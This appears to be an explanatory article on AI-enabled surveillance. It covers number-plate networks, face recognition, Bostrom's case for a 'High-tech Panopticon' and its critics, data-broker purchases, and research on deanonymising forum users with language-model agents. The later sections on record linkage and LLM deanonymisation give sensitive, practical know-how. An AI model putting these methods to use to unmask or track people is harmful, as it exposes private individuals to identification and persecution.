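# AI surveillance as a safeguard against catastrophe and as a tool of authoritarian control

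## What AI surveillance and social control mean

AI surveillance means watching people with software that recognises, interprets or ranks what they do. Police forces use it to find wanted cars and faces, welfare offices to pick out suspicious claims, and security services to follow dissidents. Private firms run part of it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in over 6,000 US cities, and that the shops, homeowners' associations and private citizens who buy the cameras own the data.

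States watched their subjects long before they had computers, but according to Sania and colleagues, AI lets them monitor a large population with far less money and far fewer people. Both the hopes and the fears about the technology stem from this change. A government that can watch everyone might find someone preparing a massacre, but it could also use the same equipment to identify everyone planning a demonstration.

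### The terms

Targeted surveillance means monitoring particular people on stated grounds of suspicion, typically by something like tapping one suspect's phone under a warrant. Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing data on a whole population, without prior suspicion of the individuals in it. Collecting the data is enough to count as mass surveillance, even if no officer ever looks at it. One system often involves both kinds, as when a detective looks up a single suspect in a database that covers everybody.

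Social control means shaping what people do through monitoring combined with rewards, penalties or restrictions. A speed camera that triggers a fine fits this definition, so the term is not in itself an accusation. Control can also affect many people who are never penalized. The *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes a "chilling effect", a fear of reprisal that spreads from journalists, activists and minorities to whole communities.

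Social scoring means rating people by their conduct, often using records from unrelated parts of life, in a way that affects how others treat them. An ordinary credit score is narrower because a bank uses past repayment to predict future repayment. It would become social scoring if a missed payment also made someone lose a school place. The usual example of social scoring is China's social credit system, a collection of records, blacklists and local schemes that reward or restrict people and firms for compliance. There is no single national score, so Sania and colleagues oversimplify when they describe the system as gathering large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring".

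Preventive policing means detecting and stopping a harmful act before anyone carries it out. Predictive policing is one method, in which police use statistics to forecast who will offend or where. Police can also prevent a crime without a forecast, for instance when a neighbour reports a bomb. Forecasts can also be used to target conduct that is not a crime. In Moscow, residents who had joined earlier protests reported arrests ahead of large holidays, before any planned protest had begun. Sania and colleagues class such arrests as "anticipatory repression".

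### From a roadside camera to a police stop

Surveillance systems with very different purposes follow the same six steps: collecting data, linking it to a person, interpreting it, flagging some of it for attention, deciding what to do, and acting. Britain's automatic number-plate recognition (ANPR) network goes through all six during an ordinary drive.

Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) software turns a camera's picture of a passing car's plate into letters and digits and attaches the time and place. The police call the result a "read". *National ANPR Service* (2025), a police data protection assessment, lists 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras, which together submit over 100 million reads a day on average (other passages give 80 or 90 million). The Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) requires fixed cameras to capture 98% of the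 plates that a person could read by eye, and to read 95% of those correctly. A camera that only just met both standards would read about 93 in 100 of those legible plates correctly. With a 5% error rate, 100 million reads a day would include about five million mistakes. These figures are based on the required minimums, and real cameras may do better or worse.

A number plate identifies a car, so the police need a second source, such as the register of vehicle keepers, to find a name. Even then, someone other than the keeper may be driving.

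The system interprets a plate simply by comparing it with lists of "vehicles of interest", which come from the Police National Computer, the driver licensing agency, the motor insurers' bureau and individual police users. A car may be listed because it is stolen, uninsured or connected with a suspect. If the plate is on a list, the system flags it by reporting a "hit" and sending an alert. For fixed cameras, the Home Office allows at most four seconds between the read and the alert, and the network must meet this target for 95% of reads.

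An officer then has to decide whether to trust the alert. The College of Policing tells British investigators that a plate match should not replace other enquiries or the officer's own discretion. Police Magazine, a US trade publication, warns that a hit alone does not give an officer legal grounds for a stop. Some US agencies have made embarrassing stops on false alerts because a database was out of date or a plate was dirty or damaged. A driver stopped in this way is a false positive, meaning an innocent person or harmless act that a detection system flags as dangerous. An officer who trusts the alert pulls the vehicle over, searches it for evidence and may make an arrest.

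Most drivers never see any of this because their plates are on no list, but the network still keeps their records for 12 months. Authorised staff can search these records to find where a car has been and which people its movements connect, though most staff may look back only 90 days. The police concede in *National ANPR Service* that many records are deleted without ever being read, and that the 12-month period needs further justification. They also draw a legal distinction that matches the one between targeted and mass surveillance. In their view, checking passing cars against a list is unlikely to interfere with the right to private life, but storing and analysing everyone's movements is likely to do so.

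Since 2021 the Home Office has added Food Standards Scotland, the Pensions Regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority and, in July 2026, the Insolvency Service to the bodies that may use the network. These additions show how an existing network attracts new users. Whether they count as function creep, a system's drift into purposes other than the one that justified building it, is arguable, because every approved body must have a law enforcement or national security role.

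### What face recognition, risk scores and language models add

Machines can easily identify cars by their number plates because the state designed the plates to be read and each one is unique. AI matters more where people carry no such identifier, or where the data are too messy for a list.

Face recognition supplies the missing label, so it belongs mainly to the linking step. Software converts a picture of a face into a string of numbers and compares it with those from stored photographs. Two pictures of the same person should give similar numbers, but never identical ones, so an operator sets a threshold for how similar they must be to count as a match. With a lower threshold, police find more of the people they want but also stop more strangers who resemble them. Sania and colleagues report that thirteen British police forces use vans that do this live on the street. They also cite outside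 auditors who found that operators have wide freedom to judge what counts as proportionate use.

Drivers can avoid plate cameras by taking the train, but face-recognition cameras can still identify them there. Moscow introduced Sfera, a face-recognition system, as a quicker way to pay on the metro. By 2022, according to reports that Sania and colleagues collected, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. This is a clear example of function creep, the use of a system beyond its original purpose, and it required no change to the cameras.

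A predictive risk score is used for the next two steps, interpreting and flagging. Developers use a program to find which features went with a known outcome in past cases, such as welfare claims that investigators found to be fraudulent. The program then scores each new claim, and the office chooses a cut-off above which someone investigates. The score describes how similar cases turned out before. It is not evidence that this claimant has done anything, and it can reproduce bias in the old cases. Amsterdam built such a tool, SlimmeCheck, to look for welfare fraud. In testing and a preliminary pilot, its developers found that it wrongly flagged applications from non-Dutch citizens, and from people with non-Western nationalities, more often than other applications. City officials dismantled it after a series of bias audits.

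Large language models are AI systems, trained on text, that can read, summarise, classify and translate it, and can write code. They extend automated interpretation to what people write and say. Older filters searched for keywords or needed many labelled examples for each new subject. With a language model, an analyst can describe the subject in ordinary words, such as messages in which somebody tries to obtain a particular poison, and search correspondence in many languages for it. The model can also help link records by pulling names and places out of separate files and writing the database queries that join them. Unlike a system that misreads a plate, a language model may take a joke for a threat or put something in a summary that the original never contained. A reviewer who reads only the summary will have no reason to doubt it.

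A surveillance system can be sophisticated in one step and simple in others. Xinjiang's police run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools biometric, medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority. The platform uses advanced image recognition to gather its data. But investigations reviewed by Sania and colleagues found simple if-then rules behind the choice of whom to detain, and those rules were enough for mass detention.

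Requiring human approval also does not guarantee that a person actually makes the decision. The Israeli military states that analysts check every target its Lavender system recommends in Gaza against international law and internal directives. Investigative reports describe analysts who spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to confirm that it was male. The difference matters for any safeguard that relies on a person to approve a machine's recommendations.

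### Why labour used to set the limit

Before software could do this work, people had to do it, and the best-documented attempt is that of the Ministry for State Security in communist East Germany, the Stasi. By the 1980s it was the largest secret police force in the world per head of population, according to the historian Jens Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi*. According to the Stasi Records Archive, the ministry employed more than 91,015 people full-time by 1988. Another 189,000 worked for it unofficially as informants, using cover names to report on their colleagues, neighbours and friends. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, which means there was about one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informant for every 85.

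The informant figure is a historian's estimate that replaced an earlier one of 174,000, and not all the informants it counts watched their fellow citizens. About 173,000 worked for the counter-intelligence units, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, which describes informants as the regime's most important instrument of repression. They were expected to report on matters ranging from political activity to opinions voiced in private.

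Every step of the Stasi's surveillance required staff. Officers opened letters, listened to telephone calls and broke into flats. They relied on paper files to connect reports with people. The surviving files run to 111 kilometres, including about 12 kilometres of file cards from some 5,700 separate indexes, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *about the archives*. Somebody then had to read and judge the reports.

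The Stasi struggled to find more staff because a secret police force has to trust its own members. Gieseke describes its hiring rules in *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from the German federal archive (Bundesarchiv). The Stasi chose its recruits and suspected anyone who applied unprompted of being an enemy spy. Party membership was in practice compulsory, and employees and their families had to break off contact with relatives in the West.

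The Stasi-Mediathek describes the East German secret police's reach as tending towards blanket coverage. This fits the number of informants better than the Stasi Records Archive's phrase "total surveillance". Even if each of the 189,000 informants had watched ten acquaintances, with no overlap, they would have covered fewer than two million of the country's 16 million people.

Britain's number plate camera network has 12,076 camera sets. Posting one person at each of them day and night would take about 51,000 people working forty-hour weeks, more than half the Stasi's full-time staff, and they would only write down number plates. The police argue in *National ANPR Service* that human observers could not do the job.

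Software has reduced the work of collecting, linking, interpreting and flagging information much more than the work of deciding what to do about it and enforcing those decisions. People must still give orders, drive patrol cars and guard prisons. In the autumn of 1989, the Stasi was close to its greatest size and had ample files on the population, but it waited in vain for the party to tell it how to proceed against the demonstrators.

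### Three questions

The most serious defence of cheap surveillance depends on whether it could prevent a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some level of technology may make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Even if he is right about the danger, it is not yet known whether any system can identify such rare attackers without producing more false positives than the police can handle.

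A separate question is how such a system affects political freedom, both while a government answers to voters and after it stops doing so. The last question is who may decide on the system's use, that is, which courts, legislatures, companies or international bodies could tell a legitimate search from an abusive one and make its operators obey.

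## The argument that mass surveillance could prevent catastrophe

Governments usually defend surveillance as a way to catch criminals and terrorists, but Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers it as a defence against catastrophes far larger than the attacks of 11 September 2001. He asks what a society could do if someone discovered an easy way to kill millions of people with materials that anyone can get. He answers that states would need to watch everybody closely enough to stop an attacker who was still preparing.

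### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a discovery. Bostrom thinks luck, not careful policy, explains why no one has drawn a black ball yet.

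Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapon. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom supposes that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had turned out to be enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason. The police could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live with police raids, paid informants and continuous digital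 monitoring.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, illustrates this luck with a calculation. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over four trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive for other reasons, and nobody could have known those reasons before doing the physics.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 is about 1.16 billion.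 As a share of population, that is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and describes three features of it. First, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even if over 99% of the population strongly disapproves of it. Second, global governance is too weak to reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so severely harmed them.

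Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even a vulnerable world might avoid catastrophe if people changed one of the three features in time.

### What surveillance could and could not prevent

The "easy nukes" scenario is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that people willing to destroy civilisation, even if they suffered for it, are likely to devastate it. The easier a weapon is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create this vulnerability. If any individual could build a city-destroying bomb, hundreds of people acting separately might do enough damage. If making a pathogen that could kill billions took five semi-skilled people a year, one successful team would be enough. Surveillance matters most for this type because the attackers are private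 individuals whom a state could in principle catch.

Mass surveillance offers much less protection when governments are the attackers. In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), technology gives a nuclear power strong reasons to attack before its rival does, for instance by letting it track every enemy submarine. The danger would remain even if each government controlled its own citizens perfectly. Bostrom suspects that domestic surveillance might even increase it, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. He also acknowledges that better monitoring could make arms treaties easier to verify. In a footnote he considers rulers who kill much of their own population to keep power, once an AI police force can put down revolts and robots can replace the workers. He thinks such rulers would often have less reason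 to kill, but if they did, surveillance would help them do it.

"Worse global warming" (Type-2b) describes harm that builds up from the actions of many people, each of whom gains a little by contributing. States can usually deal with this by penalising polluters afterwards, even if a few escape. But Bostrom says the authorities might have to intervene early if an invention made criminal organisations far easier to expand, or if a mob grew by killing everyone who refused to join.

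The remaining category, Type-0, covers accidents, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. In 1954, scientists predicted that a nuclear test would yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen. Surveillance of the public would not have caught the error in their calculation.

### Why Bostrom rejects the milder remedies

Deterrence works on people who care what happens to them. By definition, the apocalyptic residual includes people who would act even if they suffered greatly for it, so even guaranteed punishment would not stop all of them.

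Bostrom argues that secrecy fails because other researchers can make the same discovery. Scientists also have little practice in keeping secrets, and an author refused by a journal can still publish online. The debate over whether to withhold some bird flu results may have drawn more attention to them. Controls on materials work well for enriched uranium but would be useless for something as common as glass. In his view, stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but if defence always remains harder than attack, this would only delay the danger.

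The remaining option is to change people's motives. If one attacker is enough to devastate civilisation, a programme to do this must reform everyone in the apocalyptic residual to succeed. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He does not show his working, but a short calculation gives the same range.

No one knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom proposes a roughly uniform prior in "log space", under which the number is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Suppose the possible numbers start at m and cover k tenfold steps, and R people are willing to attack. Devastation follows if R is at least the number needed, so its probability is log₁₀(R/m)/k. Halving R reduces this by log₁₀(2)/k, or about 0.30/k. The risk therefore falls by about 10 percentage points if the range covers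 three steps, and by about 5 if it covers six.

The formula gives a fall in percentage points, which matches Bostrom's percentages only if the initial risk is close to 100%. If the initial risk were 50%, a fall of 10 points would cut it by a fifth. The formula also holds only while the number of willing people stays within the range. Bostrom thinks the residual may include more than one person in a million, which is about 7,700 people worldwide. If each of them could kill a million people, about 1,160 successful attacks would pass the 15% threshold. Halving the residual would leave 3,850 people, still far more than enough, so it would have no benefit.

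The same arithmetic applies to surveillance, though Bostrom does not use it there. Take 7,700 willing attackers and suppose the number needed to cause a catastrophe is between 1 and 10,000. Police who stopped half of them would cut the risk from about 97% to 90%. To halve the risk, they would have to stop about 99 in every 100. Moderately good surveillance would therefore reduce the risk little more than moderately successful persuasion, which is why Bostrom's requirement of "extremely high reliability" matters so much.

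### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom sketches a system that might be reliable enough, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles.

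Bostrom explains in a note that he deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers of everything such a system could do. His version blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and uses both software and people to check the officers for abuse. He also mentions a variant in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive the original if at least ten of them vote to investigate.

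Bostrom argues that the system may soon be affordable. If the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, he writes, states could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. At that price, monitoring everyone in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, which puts the cost at about 1.2%, slightly more than Bostrom states. The share falls to about 0.8% if world GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and gives a total of roughly $135 trillion. Market rates are more suitable for costing cameras and computers, which countries buy on world markets, and purchasing power parity is more suitable for the wages of local staff.

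The assumption that $140 per person a year would be enough matters more than this difference, and Bostrom offers no breakdown to support it. Tags for a thousand people would have a budget of $140,000 a year. At the average world output per person in 2019, about $11,400, this would pay twelve salaries, or about three people on duty at any time, and leave nothing for equipment. Software would have to dismiss almost all the data without human help. Bostrom expects savings on police, courts and prisons to exceed the cost, but only if the system works as intended.

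He describes two ways a society might come to accept it. People might drift into it through convenience, as they did with mobile phones, or a disaster might frighten governments into a crash programme. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean imprisoning about 770,000 innocent people worldwide. A milder policy would tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", which works only if the list contains the attackers.

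### The case for building it early

Bostrom argues that if a government waits until a particular danger appears before building a surveillance system, it might be too late. A reliable system would take many years to build, and winning political support would take even longer. A laboratory could publish a harmless-looking result, and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon. The authorities might then have only days or even hours to respond.

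Bostrom therefore considers building the full capability in advance and leaving most of it unused. The police could turn it on at short notice, so the world would already have escaped one part of the semi-anarchic condition. This proposal depends on somebody noticing the danger before the first attack. Bostrom concedes that the interval between a visible danger and the deadline for action "could even be negative", in which case a system on standby would miss the first attacker. Operators would also have little evidence that a system they had never fully used could catch anyone.

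Bostrom acknowledges that building a surveillance system and keeping it on standby creates a political risk, even if nobody intends to use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when a worse government took over. Bostrom calls the result "turnkey totalitarianism". Technical safeguards might reduce this risk, for example by requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system could operate. He warns in a note that people could subvert a well-meant project, or that other governments could copy it without the safeguards.

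He replies that refusing to build a surveillance system might be riskier, because a careful system designed in calm conditions could prevent a frightened government from building a crude one in a crisis. This might happen, but he gives no evidence that it is the more likely outcome. The earlier work could equally leave that government with better surveillance equipment.

Readers have often taken the paper as a call for mass surveillance. After Bostrom gave a TED talk on the subject in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran an article headlined *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, in which he replied that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The text supports him. He presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger surveillance, with a weight roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and explicitly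 gives no judgement on the overall balance. He also writes almost nothing about the disadvantages, on the grounds that they are already well known. But the misreading is understandable, because the paper's opening summary states that a general defence against cheap mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking biotechnology equipment and vetting laboratory staff.

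### Whether the urn contains a black ball

Nielsen proposes a contrasting view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its extinction near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He believed something like this for most of his life but now doubts it. This hypothesis and Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis could both be true, because a technology that killed a fifth of humanity would devastate civilisation in Bostrom's sense without causing human extinction.

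No experiment can settle whether the hypothesis is true. As Nielsen points out, it concerns all possible future technologies, and the discovery of one cheap doomsday weapon would not prove that such a discovery had been nearly inevitable. He illustrates the uncertainty with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium dust, each grain thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the sands, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example concerns another planet, but it shows how a civilisation could have good reason to feel safe until it discovered the danger.

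### How many people want mass death

Bostrom gives no source for his figure of more than one person in a million. His historical examples are Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. These were organisations with leaders and aims, and a group with political aims may respond to threats or bargaining, unlike a person who simply wants everyone dead. Bostrom himself notes that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than would hack maliciously.

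However, Bostrom's argument can still hold if the figure is much lower. In the easy nukes scenario, several hundred people each prepared to destroy one city would be enough, even if none of them wanted to end civilisation. Bostrom thinks their motives could include revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. If only one person in 100 million were willing, there would still be 77 of them. That might be too few to devastate the world with one bomb each, but it would be more than enough with a pathogen that needed only one release. The argument therefore depends more on how much harm one person could do than on exactly how many people would want to do it.

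A willing attacker also needs the skill to carry out the method, and today employers can screen the small group of people who could make a dangerous pathogen. Bostrom accepts this for the first few years after a discovery, before the method becomes easy enough for ordinary people. His case for watching everyone applies once they can use it, if that ever happens.

### Whether defence can keep pace

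Whether an invention is catastrophic depends on what else exists when it appears. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which became much easier to live with once there were fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Likewise, the danger of a new pathogen depends on the immunity people already have. Better vaccines and protective equipment might therefore turn a black ball grey without mass surveillance.

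Bostrom's definitions allow for this. He writes that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable, and a weapon that existing defences could handle would not make devastation "extremely likely". The disagreement is about timing. An attacker may need to use a pathogen only once, while a vaccine must reach billions of people, so defenders could lose even if they invented the vaccine on the same day. It is also unclear who would pay for the defence. Nielsen observes that markets undersupply safety because its benefits go to everyone, and suggests taxing technologies for the dangers they create.

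In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too early on steering research. He objects to the picture of invention as blind draws from an urn. He argues that technologies depend on one another, so researchers could map those dependencies, find the dangerous regions and avoid them. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who does not know every car part in detail but has a clear idea of which groups of parts tend to fail. As a start, he points to existing forecasting methods that combine patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations.

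Ćirković admits that such a map might be too complex to draw, but replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Attackers could also read the map, which is a more awkward problem. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself produce dangerous information, and Nielsen worries that merely naming a destructive possibility may be almost enough to bring it about. The map would therefore have to be secret, which raises Szilard's difficulty again.

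### Whether surveillance breeds extremists

Ćirković also argues that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the group it is supposed to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites an alien civilisation to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise a significant fraction of the residual. Tighter policing could then create more enemies of humanity, and governments would respond by tightening it further.

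The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a novel and theoretical writing on totalitarianism, and Ćirković offers no data on how many people surveillance has radicalised. Bostrom's own arithmetic also implies that the effect is limited. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 points of risk, doubling it adds no more than that. Surveillance would have to multiply the number of extremists many times to cancel the benefit of a system that stopped nearly all of them. If the system stopped only half, doubling the number of extremists would cancel its entire benefit.

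Ćirković proposes resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged. He accepts that this would never reduce the residual to zero, but argues that it could buy time. This argument is stronger than the 5–10% estimate suggests. If each member of the residual has the same small chance of attacking in a given year, halving their number roughly doubles the expected wait for the first attack. Those extra years could be valuable if defenders were close to a vaccine or some other protection.

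He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that an unlucky world might need something like the Panopticon. Nielsen is more reluctant and says it is "not at all clear any benefit is worth the cost". But he also finds it surprising how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that they hold more information than the Stasi did. He wants researchers to find out why, and to look for a form of "provably beneficial surveillance" that would suppress catastrophic threats while protecting ordinary freedoms, though this is still a research question without a design.

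### Whether every state would have to join

The number of countries that must take part in surveillance depends on the weapon. If attackers had to carry a bomb into a city, a country that watched its own territory and borders would gain some protection even if its neighbours did nothing. If the weapon were a pathogen that spreads around the world, one unwatched country could be enough to allow a disaster. Bostrom writes that in that case it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to install the necessary controls, whatever its constitution said about privacy. He likens a country that refused these controls to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

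The strongest argument for mass surveillance also requires a degree of global governance that has never existed. The history Bostrom recounts gives little reason to expect it. Governments knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. They did protect the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, but that treaty restricted certain chemicals and did not require any country to monitor its whole population. A partial surveillance system could expose people to most of the political dangers while giving them little protection from a pathogen.

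Bostrom replies that states need not all agree. Under the hypothesis, one superpower could become dominant enough to impose the controls on everyone else in an emergency, and it would not have to use "only fully legitimate means". Most of the people being watched would then have no vote in choosing the government watching them.

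## How AI collects, links and reads data on whole populations

The surveillance systems that governments run today mostly start with records that people already leave when they make a call, drive to work, post a comment or open an app. Phone companies, advertisers and websites keep these records for their own purposes, and a state can intercept them, demand them, copy them from public pages or buy them. Bostrom's Panopticon would instead start with a new sensor worn around every person's neck.

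### Where the data come from

A phone company has to know who is calling whom to connect and bill calls, so it holds metadata, meaning data about a communication rather than its content. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) pays the operator AT&T to search and analyse its phone records. Infobae's *La agencia migratoria ICE paga a AT&T por acceder a registros* (2026), which relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports payments of more than $2.1 million in 2025 and more than $2.2 million in August 2026. According to documents that two campaign groups obtained earlier, the collection contains over a trillion records. AT&T also carries calls for other operators, so the surveillance specialist Christopher Soghoian thinks it may hold records of conversations between two people who are not its customers.

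Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Lakana 360, a platform run by Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Some people own more than one SIM card, so it may cover fewer than 25 million people. The platform collects text messages and the content of voice calls as well as call records. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude language models, discovered the platform because the consultant who built it had used Claude to write the software.

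Public social media posts are easier to collect than conversations in private groups, since anyone can copy a public page. An operator whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government extracted conversations in bulk from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels while looking for Uyghurs in Syria. An Iranian unit distributed a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-time tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

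Commercially available information means personal data, such as location and browsing records, that governments can buy from brokers. Much of it comes from phone apps and online advertising. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects press reports on what the US military has bought. US Special Operations Command paid for location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, by Bang and Gallagher, describes a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden wrote that the tax authority, the FBI and the border agency have also bought phone location data, browsing data or both.

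The full extent of these purchases is unknown. The Defense Department has confirmed that it is a customer but has not said how much it buys. US intelligence agencies published their first report on their commercial data in September 2026. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should make police agencies disclose theirs too.

### Linking records to one person

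A single record rarely reveals much. It might show that a phone was on a certain street at nine in the morning, but an analyst has to link it to other records to learn whose phone it was and what else that person did.

The simplest way to link two databases is to look for an identifier they share, such as a name or telephone number. ICE used a tool called FALCON-SA, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, to link government and commercial records in this way. Ordinary transactions keep such databases up to date. Raw Story's *Privacy nightmare unleashed as Trump's ICE finds 'unregulated' way to track people* (2026) reports that when someone opens a new credit card, the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian pass identifying details from the credit file to Thomson Reuters, which supplies ICE. A person who has moved to avoid the authorities may therefore reveal their new address by applying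 for a card.

Location data can identify people even if the seller has removed their names. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Singling out a person's record does not by itself reveal their name, but the phone's overnight location is usually the owner's home. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* describes Webloc, a product that can select all the phones in a city block and follow them to their owners' homes or workplaces. An officer can then find out who lives at the address.

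Other methods link records after the identifier has changed. AT&T's service can attribute several phones to one target and detect SIM card swaps. Lakana 360 can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards and match people against Mali's biometric civil registry. One Iranian developer used Claude to design parts of a platform that recognised number plates and intercepted phone identifiers, a combination that could show which phone travels in which car.

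These links are inferences, and some will be wrong. Two brothers may share a car, or a man may give his old phone to his daughter. If the system merges their records, the resulting file will describe two people as one, even if every later step works correctly.

### Identifying people from what they write

An anonymous account that shares no identifier with any other record can still reveal its owner's job in one post, city in another and favourite film in a third. A skilled investigator could always combine such hints to identify the owner, but this took hours, and most people were protected because they were not worth the effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that protection remains.

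In one experiment, researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that the results could be checked. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent with web search then tried to work out who the person was. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and made no guess for the rest, so 90% of its guesses were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so investigating a million accounts at that price would cost $1 million to $4 million.

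The researchers also built a method for searching large collections of accounts without using the web. Language models summarize each account, software finds the most similar summaries, and a model compares the closest candidates and either picks one or declines. The researchers can require more confidence before accepting a match to get fewer but more reliable matches. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, they looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, they found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, which compares listed facts such as employers and cities, found 0.1%. The 45.1% figure is approximate, because a separate test of how the number of candidates affects the result gave 33.0% with the same number of candidates and the same precision.

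People who rarely post still have some protection, because matching accounts works much less well when they reveal less. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users across forums using only their opinions of films, they found 2.8% of users at 99% precision. At 90% precision, they found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may be too high for real anonymous users, because people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are probably not trying hard to hide. Every person in the main tests also had a match among the candidates. An investigator will often search for someone who is not there, and each such search is another chance to accuse a stranger. The researchers express this as

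precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of searches for which a correct match exists. Of those searches, T is the share that finds the right person and M the share that finds a wrong one. F is the share of the remaining, hopeless searches that produce a name anyway.

The researchers calculate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a correct match, the method would still find about 9% of those matches, and 90% of the names it returned would be right. This estimate is fragile because it requires that no more than about one in a million searches without a correct match return a name, and the test included only 5,000 such searches. Even if none of them returned a name, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and then fewer than two in every 100 names would be right.

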